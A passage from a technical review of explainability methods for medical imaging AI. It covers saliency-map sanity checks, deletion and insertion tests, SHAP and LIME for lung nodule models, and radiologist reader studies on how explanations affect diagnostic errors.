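| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
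| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

No method passed all four tests on either collection. However, even a faithful heatmap method can fail the repeatability test. Two copies of a network can reach the same accuracy in different ways, as the ten versions of Dyrba's Alzheimer's network did, and their maps should then differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not agree, but consider some agreement desirable.

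XRAI, by contrast, was the most repeatable method, with an SSIM of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia, but its maps changed too little when the network lost everything it had learned. High repeatability alone does not make a method useful, because a method that drew the same map for every network would be perfectly repeatable.

### The randomisation test

The idea of testing heatmaps with random weights comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Its first author, Julius Adebayo, later led the study of planted shortcuts and also worked with Arun.

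The test starts with a trained network and its heatmap for one image. The researcher replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers and makes a new heatmap, then also randomises the layer before it, and so on back to the first, making a new heatmap each time. The researcher compares each new map with the original using a measure such as SSIM. In another version, the researcher randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact.

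*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* illustrates the principle with a two-input model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the two weights. If randomisation changes the trained weights from (3, −1) to (0.2, 1.5), the explanation changes with them, so the gradient passes the test. A program that only traced edges would fail, because it never uses the weights. On a chest X-ray, it would outline the ribs and the heart, and a doctor might find the result convincing.

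*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a companion test in which the researcher trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it cannot learn any real connection between image and disease. Its heatmaps should differ clearly from those of the network trained on the correct labels.

Passing the test shows that a heatmap depends on what the network learned, but not that it represents this correctly. If a faulty program reversed the sign of every attribution, evidence for pneumonia would appear as evidence against it, but the heatmaps would still change with the weights and so pass. The test also doesn't check whether the network relies on signs of disease, so a heatmap can easily pass even when the network relies on a letter printed on the X-ray.

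Some researchers nevertheless treat passing the randomisation test as evidence that heatmaps are reliable in general. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* randomised three networks, found that the similarity of the Grad-CAM maps fell, and concluded that the maps give reliable insights into what drives the predictions. The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the networks' weights.

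Failing a sanity check is also harder to interpret than it first seemed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that the original tests ignored whether an attribution was positive or negative. Integrated gradients fails those tests but passes when the sign is included. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to highlight that object. Guided backpropagation, which had become the standard example of a failing method, passed this version.

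Studies of medical images confirm that a method can pass the randomisation test on one type of image and fail it on another. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM passed on both of Arun's chest X-ray datasets, while integrated gradients failed on both. When another group ran the same four tests on arm X-rays, integrated gradients and the plain gradient passed the randomisation test and Grad-CAM failed. *Signal or noise?* reports that on electrocardiograms, the maps of most methods lost nearly all resemblance to the originals after randomisation, but those of guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient kept some.

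Arun and colleagues passed a method only if its randomised map resembled the original less than two different patients' maps resembled each other. This threshold is easier to meet for a method whose maps look much the same for every patient.

One of their results does not depend on that mark. SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located pneumonia better with random weights than with trained ones. Training made no significant difference for integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Any overlap between these maps and the disease must have come largely from the image itself.

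### The network's fault or the heatmap's?

A heatmap that misses the disease may still accurately show which parts of the image the network used. The Stanford researchers give three possible explanations for poor localisation. The network may be sound but the heatmap method faulty, the heatmap method may be sound but the network may rely on a shortcut, or both may be faulty. In the first case, a hospital might reject a network that works. The researchers conclude that overlap scores make it difficult, if not impossible, to tell these cases apart.

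Arun and colleagues give examples of diagnostic cues that an outline leaves out. Most of a chest drain may lie outside the outlined pneumothorax, and a portable X-ray suggests the patient is already in hospital, which makes pneumonia more likely. A network that used either cue would score lower for localisation even if its heatmap were entirely faithful.

*Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* trained each network on CheXpert images five times, changing only the random starting weights. The overlap between the networks' heatmaps and the experts' regions varied substantially from run to run, so the same heatmap method can score better or worse depending on which trained copy of a network it explains.

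Deletion and insertion tests leave the experts' outlines aside and compare the map with the network's behaviour. In a deletion test, a program removes pixels from the image in order of heat, hottest first, and records the network's score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the hottest pixels first, so the score should rise quickly. In both, the result is the average score over the steps:

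Score = (1/L) × Σₖ f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here L is the number of steps and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after step k. A low value is good for deletion and a high value for insertion.

Suppose the network in the earlier example, which detects a scanner's label instead of the tumour, scores 0.9 when the label is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Each test has four steps, each covering a quarter of the pixels. One heatmap is hottest on the label, while another is hottest on the tumour and its test reaches the label only in the last step.

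| Heatmap | Overlap with tumour | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest on the label | None | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Hottest on the tumour | High | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The map of the label fails on localisation but does as well as possible on deletion and insertion, which suggests a fault in the network. The map of the tumour does as well as possible on localisation but fails on the other two measures, so a developer who measured only overlap would choose it. A map that does badly on all three probably misrepresents the network, and the developer still does not know what the network relies on.

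DeGrave and colleagues ran a test much like a single deletion step, replacing the hottest tenth of each X-ray with pixels from an average COVID-19 image. The main weakness of deletion is that an image with black or grey holes looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the network reacts to the hole, not because it has lost evidence. Filling the hole with pixels from an average image avoids some of this problem.

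Duplicate evidence can also distort the result. If pneumonia affects both lungs and either one is enough for a high score, removing one lung from the image barely changes the score, even if the heatmap marked that lung correctly.

Each measure misses something different, so it makes sense to report several together. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* reported four for all 47 of its test patients: deletion, insertion, sensitivity to random weights, and the share of attribution inside the lesion. It compared that share with the lesion's share of the image area, which an uninformative map would match on average. It also cautions that these measures describe the consistency of the model and its explanations, and are not evidence that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures.

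### Vision transformers

All the networks in the chest X-ray benchmarks were convolutional. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide the image into square patches, for instance 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In each layer, the network updates its description of each patch using a weighted average of information from all the patches. The weights, called attention, add up to 1. Often the network also combines information from the patches into an extra item in the same way, and uses that item to make the final diagnosis.

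Attention seems to provide a heatmap without extra calculation, because the network already computes the weights. Attention rollout is a common technique that combines these weights across layers. If the extra item gives patch A a weight of 0.8 in the last layer, and patch A took half its content from patch B in the layer before, then B receives a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through A.

A patch's attention weight measures how much information the patch passes on, not how that information affects the score. A patch with a large weight can hardly affect the diagnosis, or can count against it. Nguyen and colleagues describe work by Chefer and colleagues that showed attention alone can mislead, and combined it with gradients to produce more accurate maps.

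Nguyen and colleagues also describe a pneumothorax study in which attention-based maps matched the abnormal regions better than Grad-CAM did, and physicians rated them higher. The result is promising for localisation and plausibility, though not for faithfulness. Grad-CAM is also a weak baseline here. In Arun's pneumothorax tests, which used a different type of network, it did no better than the average outline.

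*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, contradicts the survey's claim that Grad-CAM and its relatives are unsuitable for vision transformers because these have no convolutional layers. The newer study, presented at a workshop of the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, applied Grad-CAM to the transformer's patch descriptions rather than to convolutional layers. It compared eleven methods, not including attention maps, on ordinary photographs and ten medical collections, including CT slices, retinal images, skin photographs and breast ultrasound.

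They used three networks: ResNet-50, which is convolutional, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, a transformer with a similar design that first learned to match pictures with captions. A different method had the best overall rank on each:

| Network | Best method overall | Grad-CAM's place |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad | 4th |
| ViT-Base | Grad-CAM | 1st |
| CLIP | Occlusion | 2nd |

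SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base. Rankings also varied with the type of image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 for photographs and 7.78 for CT slices. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a heatmap method for their network and type of image, and check it on that combination before use.

This general conclusion is better supported than the ranking itself. The supplementary results of *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* give Grad-CAM an average rank of 4.50 for the photographs on ResNet-50, not 2.67. Two measures have identical values for every method on the photographs, although they should differ because one is based on the network's confidence and the other on whether its answer is correct. For two of the medical collections, ResNet-50 assigned nearly every image to the same class,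 so there was little for its heatmaps to explain.

The benchmark also measures faithfulness and stability separately. On photographs with ViT-Base, Grad-CAM tied for the best average rank with a combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, but a slight change to the image altered Grad-CAM's maps more than twice as much as the combination's (0.40 against 0.15 on the benchmark's sensitivity measure). A method with a good overall rank could therefore give a doctor noticeably different maps for two scans of the same patient.

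The new benchmark adds less on chest X-rays than its size suggests. Kowsar and colleagues excluded both chest X-ray sets in their source collection because the networks' predictions on them were too unbalanced or unstable. Their "localisation" score measures how quickly the network's original prediction returns as the hottest regions are restored to a blurred image, so it is closer to an insertion test than to a comparison with experts' outlines. They scored only images that the networks had classified correctly, and acknowledge that heatmaps for incorrect predictions still need study.

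## Lung CT with SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM

Radiologists judge lung nodules, which are roundish spots up to 3 centimetres across, by features such as size and ragged edges. A heatmap can mark a nodule on a lung scan, but it cannot show which of these features raised the model's cancer score. Some nodules are early lung cancers, while others come from infections such as tuberculosis. Doctors find more nodules as they order more computed tomography (CT) scans, which use X-rays to image the chest in thin slices.

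An AI system for nodules can be a neural network that takes in the scan itself, or a conventional model that converts measurements of the nodule into a probability of cancer. A radiologist can take the measurements, or radiomics software can calculate many numbers describing the nodule's shape, brightness and texture. *A Comprehensive Review of Radiomics in Pulmonary Nodule Management* finds that existing clinical models for nodules are often inconsistent and inaccurate, and that radiomics can improve on them. When the inputs are measurements, the explanation is a list of numbers instead of a heatmap, and researchers often use SHAP to produce it.

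### Eleven features of a nodule

In *Predictive model of malignancy probability in pulmonary nodules based on multicenter data*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 830 patients from a hospital in Sichuan, China. All had a nodule 5 to 30 millimetres across and a definite tissue diagnosis. They started with 23 facts about each patient and scan and kept the 11 that best predicted cancer. They compared six types of model and chose gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

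The model had an AUC of 0.873 on 249 patients held back for testing, but only 0.726 on 330 patients from a second hospital. Huang and colleagues see the external test as support for the model's robustness, although the drop is large. They also seem to have chosen the 11 features before setting the test patients aside, which may have inflated the first AUC.

SHAP gives each feature a positive or negative number for each patient. To rank the features, the researchers averaged the absolute values of these numbers over the patients. The table lists the ranks of the seven yes-or-no signs beside the share of nodules in the first hospital that were malignant. Density, age, sex and diameter ranked third to sixth.

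| SHAP rank | Sign on the scan | Patients with it | Malignant with it | Malignant without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blood vessels converging on the nodule | 638 | 80% | 41% |
| 2 | Lung lining pulled towards the nodule | 506 | 74% | 66% |
| 7 | Air-filled airways visible inside | 196 | 91% | 64% |
| 8 | Spiculation (spikes at the edge) | 272 | 76% | 68% |
| 9 | Small air pockets inside | 104 | 87% | 68% |
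| 10 | Calcium deposits | 20 | 15% | 72% |
| 11 | Lobed outline | 688 | 72% | 65% |

Calcium ranked second to last, although it is the strongest sign in the table for the few patients who have it. If it lowered the score by about 0.5 in those 20 patients and hardly changed it in the other 810, its average effect would be only about 0.02, less than that of a sign that shifts everyone's score by 0.05. A doctor assessing a calcified nodule should therefore look at that patient's SHAP values, not the ranking.

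The ranking also depends on who was in the study. Because every patient had a tissue diagnosis, 71% of the nodules were malignant, far more than among all nodules that doctors find. Malignancy was more common in women than in men (79% against 61%) and less common in smokers than in non-smokers (62% against 74%). Smoking does not protect against lung cancer, so these figures probably reflect which patients doctors sent for biopsy or surgery. The final model used sex but not smoking. SHAP can correctly show that being female raised a patient's score, even if the reason is how the hospital selected its patients.

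### Dividing a score between features

SHAP uses a rule from game theory, proposed by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a group's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to models in general. SHAP treats the features as players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for a given patient and its average output.

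A model with two features, large diameter and spiculation, might output 0.2 when given neither, 0.5 when given only large diameter, 0.4 when given only spiculation, and 0.9 when given both. Shapley values split the 0.7 difference between the last output and the first across the two features. Each feature's contribution depends on which is added first, so its Shapley value is the average over both orders.

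| Order | D adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|
| D first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| S first | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The shares of 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 0.7, as they must in any order.

With M features there are M! possible orders. Let v(A) be the model's output when it knows only the features in a set A. Feature i adds v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) whenever exactly the features in A come before it. Those features can come in |A|! different orders and the remaining ones in (M − |A| − 1)! orders, so the average over all orders is

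φᵢ = Σ_A [|A|! (M − |A| − 1)! / M!] × [v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A)]

where the sum runs over every set A that leaves out i. With two features, both weights are ½, as in the table.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that, taken together, only the Shapley value's way of dividing a prediction among features satisfies. The shares add up to the total. Two features that always contribute equally get equal shares. A feature that never changes the output gets nothing. If a model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of their shares. These properties make the division fair in a precise sense, but not easy to interpret.

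In the example, D alone adds 0.3 and S alone adds 0.2, but together they add 0.7, because the model gives an extra 0.2 to a nodule that is both large and spiculated. The rule splits this extra 0.2 equally between D and S, so the resulting numbers don't show that it came from the combination. A doctor who reads "spiculation: 0.3" might think the score would be 0.3 lower if the edge were smooth. It would fall by 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5, if learning that the edge is smooth has the same effect as not knowing about it.

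### Many features, and features that overlap

Eleven features form 2,048 possible sets, which a computer can go through one by one. A hundred features form about 10³⁰, which it cannot. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore tries a sample of sets and fits a linear formula to the outputs, in which each feature adds a fixed amount when it is present. The fit gives a set of size |A| the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, |A|) × |A| × (M − |A|)]

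where C(M, |A|) is the number of sets of that size. For 11 features, a set of one or ten has a weight of 0.091, about 126 times that of a set of five or six. The smallest and largest sets tell the most about single features, because they show what one feature does alone and what happens when only one is missing. With these weights and all possible sets, the fitted amounts are exactly the Shapley values.

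Most models cannot run without a value for diameter. Kernel SHAP substitutes diameters from other patients, runs the model on each, and averages the outputs. It draws these diameters as if they were unrelated to the features it has kept, such as spiculation and density. Aas and colleagues warn that when features depend on each other, the explanations can be very wrong, even for a simple linear model.

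Suppose a model gives a large nodule a score of 0.8, against an average of 0.5. Its inputs include diameter and volume, each of which determines the other in these patients, but the model uses only diameter. Kernel SHAP fills in missing inputs without requiring them to fit the known ones, so it gives the full 0.3 to diameter and nothing to volume. Aas and colleagues would use only values that fit the known inputs. Knowing the volume then reveals the diameter, so each gets 0.15. Kernel SHAP's answer describes the model's formula more directly, while theirs describes the information available to the model. By their standard, Kernel SHAP's answer is an error, but a developer looking for a faulty input might well prefer it.

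Kernel SHAP may test the model on impossible patients, such as one with a 25-millimetre nodule that has the volume of a 6-millimetre one. The model's training did not establish how to score such a case. Aas and colleagues suggest estimating how the features depend on each other and presenting one combined value for a group of closely related features.

Radiomic features overlap a great deal. *LungCraft*, a system for diagnosing lung cancer, reports its five most influential features by average SHAP value: entropy (0.62), the ratio of surface area to volume (0.54), contrast (0.51), sphericity (0.47) and homogeneity (0.43). For nodules of equal volume, a higher surface ratio means lower sphericity, so these two features partly describe the same property. The surface ratio also depends on size. A sphere 10 millimetres across has a ratio of 0.6 per millimetre, and one 20 millimetres across has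 a ratio of 0.3. *LungCraft* interprets a high ratio as a sign of an irregular, aggressive tumour, but it could also come from a small, round nodule.

Some radiomic features have no obvious meaning for a doctor. *Radiomic model with SHAP-based interpretability for predicting invasiveness of pure ground-glass nodules* used 235 surgically removed hazy nodules and predicted which were invasive cancers with an AUC of 0.832 on test cases. The top feature in its SHAP ranking was "log_sigma_2_0mm_3D_firstorder_Range", the gap between the highest and lowest values in the nodule after a filter has emphasised details about two millimetres in size. Even if the SHAP value is faithful to the model, a radiologist cannot check by eye whether the feature is high or whether it should matter.

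### What replaces a missing piece of a scan

SHAP can also explain a network that takes in the whole scan. A scan has too many pixels to treat each one as a feature, so researchers usually divide the image into regions and use those as features. They then have to fill in any region they remove. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) notes that black, a popular choice, is quite arbitrary, and that using a different colour can change the resulting map considerably.

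In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) explained a network that outlined lymph nodes and the spleen on CT scans. They removed regions of a scan by setting them to −1024 Hounsfield units, the density value for air. They tested 1,000 combinations of regions when the regions were about nine whole organs, and 2,000 when they were several hundred smaller blocks. Regular blocks often scored best on faithfulness, but regions that followed the organs were easier to interpret clinically.

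Air is a less suitable substitute inside the lung than outside the body, because the lung also contains blood and tissue. Replacing a nodule with pure air leaves a hole darker than the surrounding lung, and a network might respond to it as a cavity. The faithfulness test of Brioso and colleagues would not reveal this problem, because it also fills removed regions with the value for air.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, argue that the replacement for removed image content should come from a healthy version of the same patient's image. A black patch could resemble some diseases instead of removing them. In a collapsed lung, for example, the normal lung markings are missing. They used generative networks to make the healthy versions, which then served as the baseline for integrated gradients. On three medical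 datasets, this gave more faithful and medically relevant maps than black, blurred or random baselines. For a nodule, the healthy version would show ordinary lung in its place. However, the map then also depends on the generative network, which could change other parts of the image.

### LIME on a CT slice

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME a year before SHAP. It also hides parts of the image and fits a linear formula. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out how the standard program works, which on a CT slice would go as follows:

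1. The program divides the slice into segments of neighbouring pixels with similar brightness, typically around 100 of them.
2. It makes 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, every segment has an even chance of staying as it is or of having all its pixels replaced by the segment's average brightness.
3. The network scores every copy.
4. Each copy gets a weight of exp(−d²/0.125), where d is 1 minus the square root of the share of segments left unaltered. An unaltered copy has a weight of 1, a copy with half its segments left about 0.5, and one with a quarter left about 0.14.
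5. The program fits a formula in which each segment adds a fixed amount to the score when it is visible, and copies with higher weights count for more. It then highlights the segments with the largest positive amounts, usually five.

Suppose a slice has only two segments, the core of a nodule and its spiky rim, and the network gives the same four scores as before: 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with the core, 0.4 with the rim and 0.9 with both. LIME gives the copy with neither segment a weight of only 0.0003, so its formula effectively has to fit only the other three. It assigns 0.5 to the core and 0.4 to the rim, where SHAP assigns 0.4 and 0.3. Each LIME value is the amount the score would drop if that segment were removed from the complete image. The two values add up to 0.9, but the scores for the complete and empty images differ by only 0.7. Lundberg and Lee regard LIME's weights as a rule of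 thumb, and obtained Kernel SHAP by replacing them with weights that yield Shapley values.

Two runs of LIME on the same slice can differ because each makes its own randomly altered copies. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the results converge as the number of copies grows. The number of copies needed to guarantee a given precision rises with the seventh power of the number of segments, so doubling the segments would require 128 times as many copies. This is a worst-case guarantee, and LIME does much better in practice. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran standard LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs, and the segment rankings scored 0.889 for agreement on a scale from 0 to 1.

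The variation gets worse when the copies carry little information. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) point out that when an image has many segments, nearly every copy has about half of them hidden. With 100 segments, about 96% of the copies keep between 40 and 60, and practically none keep 90. LIME is supposed to describe how the network behaves close to the real image, but almost none of its copies are close to it. If the network gives these half-hidden images nearly the same score, the formula has almost nothing to fit. Rashid and colleagues instead draw copies evenly across all numbers of hidden segments and then adjust the weights.

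Another remedy is to repeat the procedure. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times for each example. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures consistency by the average rank correlation between runs. A hospital could calculate this for its own scans. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) notes that someone who sees an explanation change may not know whether LIME or the network caused it. Fixing the random numbers would make the map identical every time, but it would hide the uncertainty.

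Running LIME repeatedly does not correct errors that recur in every run, and two of these could easily affect lung nodules. One arises because a solid nodule is often fairly uniform in brightness. If the nodule forms one segment, replacing it with its own average brightness leaves it almost unchanged, so LIME may assign it almost no importance even when the diagnosis depends on it. Lindl and colleagues show a similar failure in a photograph of a sticking plaster. They tried eight replacement colours, and none made LIME rank the plaster first. It ranked first when they used a generative network to fill the gap with plausible surroundings. That network was trained on photographs of places and faces, so a lung version would need its own training.

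The other error comes from the segment borders. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple detector that responds only when an entire shape is visible. If the shape lies within one segment, LIME gives that segment a weight of about 1. If the shape spreads over four segments, each gets only about 1/8, because the detector responds only in copies of the image where all four are visible. A large nodule split across several segments could look less important than a small one contained in a single segment.

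*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in radiology and nuclear medicine*, a literature review, describes the use of LIME in CT studies of COVID-19. LIME's segments followed the anatomy better than square patches do, but they marked the disease imprecisely, and some highlighted areas were in the chest wall, where there is no infection. The review treats this as a weakness of LIME. The networks could also have learned a shortcut, as with the COVID-19 X-rays, and a LIME map alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

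### Three radiologists and 912 images

Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, report an unusually large benefit from Grad-CAM heatmaps. Three board-certified radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without and then with the heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%.

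The design cannot support that conclusion. Every radiologist read the images without heatmaps first, and the paper mentions no washout period, so practice and memory could explain part of the gain in accuracy and speed. A second reading without any help would have shown how much of the gain came from rereading the same images.

The radiologists in the study also never saw the network's answer without a heatmap. A heatmap centred on a nodule can easily reveal that the network suspects cancer, so they may have benefited from the answer alone. In the studies of retinal photographs and brain tumours, nearly all the improvement came from the model's answer.

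The 912 images that the radiologists read appear to have come from only 24 patients. The paper does not identify the images, but the network's test set also contained 912, with 38 from each of 24 patients, half of whom had cancer. The validation set was the same size. An accuracy of 96.7% means about 30 wrong answers per reader, and 99.9% means about one. Since each patient contributed 38 images, a reader could show the whole improvement by misjudging one patient on most slices the first time and getting that patient right the second time.

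Nady and colleagues give no confidence intervals, sensitivity, specificity or separate results for the three readers. They report the percentage by which reading times fell, but not the times themselves. In ordinary work, a radiologist searches a complete scan for a nodule that is usually not there. The readers in this study only had to decide whether a single slice showed cancer, and half of the slices did, so they had much less searching to do. The 25% saving on single slices is therefore weak evidence of how much time a radiologist would save on a whole scan.

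The paper's other figures also warrant caution. The heatmaps reportedly had an average IoU of 0.72 with the radiologists' outlines across all 912 images, although half the images in the test set came from patients without cancer. In the Stanford chest X-ray benchmark, even the radiologists scored no higher than 0.72 on any finding. The network received images shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. If a slice covers 35 centimetres, each pixel is 2.7 millimetres wide, so a nodule under 3 millimetres covers about one pixel.

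The results for the best network contradict each other. The paper reports a sensitivity of 98.4%, a specificity of 100% and an AUC of 0.959, but a network that detects 98.4% of cancers with no false alarms must have an AUC of at least 0.984. The reported accuracy of 99.9% is also too high if half the images show cancer, because that sensitivity and specificity would then give an accuracy of 99.2%.

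Three radiologists reportedly did better and worked faster on a second reading, when they also had heatmaps. The heatmaps may have helped, but the result is also compatible with no benefit. The study provides even less evidence about over-reliance. One of the networks in the paper got seven of the 912 test images wrong, all of them missed cancers. If the heatmaps came from a similarly accurate network, the radiologists hardly ever saw one that supported a wrong answer.

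## Mammography and the effect of explanations on radiologists' errors

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect radiologists from an AI's mistakes by showing them mammograms (breast X-rays) with some incorrect AI suggestions. Long before deep learning, radiologists used imperfect computer-aided detection (CAD) programs that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. In one older experiment that the paper cites, radiologists with CAD were more likely to miss disease that the program had also missed.

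In the new experiment, 92 radiologists scored both breasts on 15 mammograms, making 2,760 decisions. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 2 means a harmless finding, 3 probably harmless, 4 suspicious and 5 highly suspicious. A one-point difference can change a patient's care, because a 3 usually leads to another scan in a few months and a 4 to a biopsy.

Participants believed that a real AI was helping them, but the researchers had written its suggestions. Of the 30 suggestions, one for each breast, eight were wrong. Four were too high and four too low, and six were off by only one point. Participants saw a suggestion only if they clicked a button, which they did for 84% of the mammograms.

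The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to seven groups. Three groups tested the effect of explanations:

- One group could see only the suggestions.
- Another could also open a heatmap.
- A third could open the heatmap and a bar chart of numerical attributes. The bars showed how strongly features such as the shape, margin and density of a mass, or the patient's age, counted for or against cancer.

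The other four groups received both kinds of explanation but differed in their "priming", meaning what they watched beforehand. One group watched nothing, and the other three watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both.

### Following the wrong suggestions

The radiologists gave the correct score 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. About a quarter of the decisions came with a wrong suggestion, but these accounted for more than half of all errors. Neither the heatmap, the heatmap with attributes, nor any of the videos made a significant difference to the errors, and neither did experience with mammography or earlier AI tools.

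The radiologists' errors also tended to go in the same direction as the suggestions. When a suggestion was too low, the radiologists' score was too low 73% of the time, and when it was too high, theirs was too high 58% of the time. In a clinic, a score that is too low is usually more dangerous, because it can delay a cancer diagnosis.

The radiologists never scored the same images without suggestions, so some of the 72% of wrong scores might have occurred anyway. The correct scores came from clinical reports and an extra reading by an experienced radiologist, not from biopsies. Radiologists often disagree by a point, but such disagreement alone would not explain why the errors followed the direction of the suggestions so closely.

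The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the explanations. If the seven groups were about equal in size, each had only about 13 radiologists, and there were only eight wrong suggestions. The attributes were also not tested well. Participants opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the attributes for more than two seconds in only 9%, so the group with both explanations was mostly a second heatmap group.

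Conditions also differed from those in a clinic. Participants worked online on their own screens, more than half of them normally read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71% had never used CAD or AI. Radiologists who use such a tool every day might learn when to distrust it.

### Explanations drawn by hand

A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps, colouring areas red for a high probability of cancer, yellow for a low one and green for none. The same expert rated the attributes for the bar charts. No network had produced the suggestions, so there was no model for the explanations to be faithful to. The experiment tested how radiologists respond to plausible-looking explanations, not how well Grad-CAM or SHAP works. Ud Din and colleagues excluded the experiment from their main analysis because the explanations were handmade.

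The maps brought no clear benefit even though an expert drew them by hand, so poor localisation does not explain the result. Had the study used computer-generated heatmaps, which often miss the disease, a developer could have blamed the heatmaps and promised better ones.

The maps' effect on radiologists' errors depends largely on what they showed when the suggestion was wrong. A red area beside a wrong suggestion of "harmless" should have made the radiologist doubt it, but a map that matched the wrong suggestion would have made it more convincing. The paper describes the maps as marking the area most likely to be considered pathological, which could fit either case.

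When a real network makes a mistake, its heatmap can also look strange, for example by highlighting a label at the edge of the film. This might make a radiologist suspicious, but a hand-drawn map of plausible disease would not raise that suspicion. The experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues therefore shows only that a plausible heatmap is not enough to help doctors catch errors, and it cannot rule out that a faithful one would help them catch some.

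### More detail and lower accuracy

Only one of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias had mostly negative results. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) describes this breast cancer experiment in full. Its 28 participants were 17 radiologists, 5 oncologists and 6 other clinicians who work with breast cancer. The paper calls the images mammograms in one line, but a companion paper confirms that they were ultrasound scans.

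The clinicians classified each scan as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten scans without help, then ten with each of four increasingly detailed displays. The AI was 81% accurate. The table gives the clinicians' estimated accuracy and their average rating, out of 5, of how understandable the AI's classification was.

| Display | Accuracy | Understandable |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 73.6% | 3.2 |
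| Answer and probabilities | 74.1% | 2.9 |
| Answer, probabilities and tumour location | 66.3% | 3.1 |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence | 66.8% | 2.7 |

Accuracy was significantly lower with either of the two displays that showed the tumour's location than with the answer alone. All four displays still gave better results than no AI. Understandability ratings fell significantly only with the most detailed display, so the decline was less steady than Ud Din and colleagues suggest. Trust did not differ significantly between displays.

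The main weakness is that every participant saw the displays in the same order, so tiredness or harder scans in the later sets could have lowered accuracy even if the added detail did no harm. The location also came from a separate network trained to outline tumours, so the result is weak evidence about heatmaps that explain a classifier's answer.

The clinicians agreed with the AI less when they saw the most detailed display. Because the AI was more accurate than they were, some of their loss of accuracy may have come from rejecting good advice rather than from over-reliance. The paper does not report the clinicians' accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, which would have settled this.

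The companion paper, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), examines the AI's confidence scores. High scores increased clinicians' trust but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. Low scores made clinicians slower and less likely to agree with the AI. Confidence scores can therefore prompt caution, but they do harm when the AI gives a wrong answer with a high score.

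A more direct approach is to tell the radiologist when to ignore the AI. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system for mammograms that sorts the AI's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and advises radiologists to rely on their own judgment for the uncertain cases. Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital presented the results at a radiology conference that ended on 3 December 2026. Radiologists' average sensitivity was 61.7% unaided, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the new system.

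The gain in sensitivity was large, but specificity and AUC did not differ significantly, and Bahl wants larger reader studies. The test set also had a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening. Without AI, only 66.4% of the cases that readers cleared were free of cancer, whereas in screening it would be above 99%.

### Comparing a mass with stored examples

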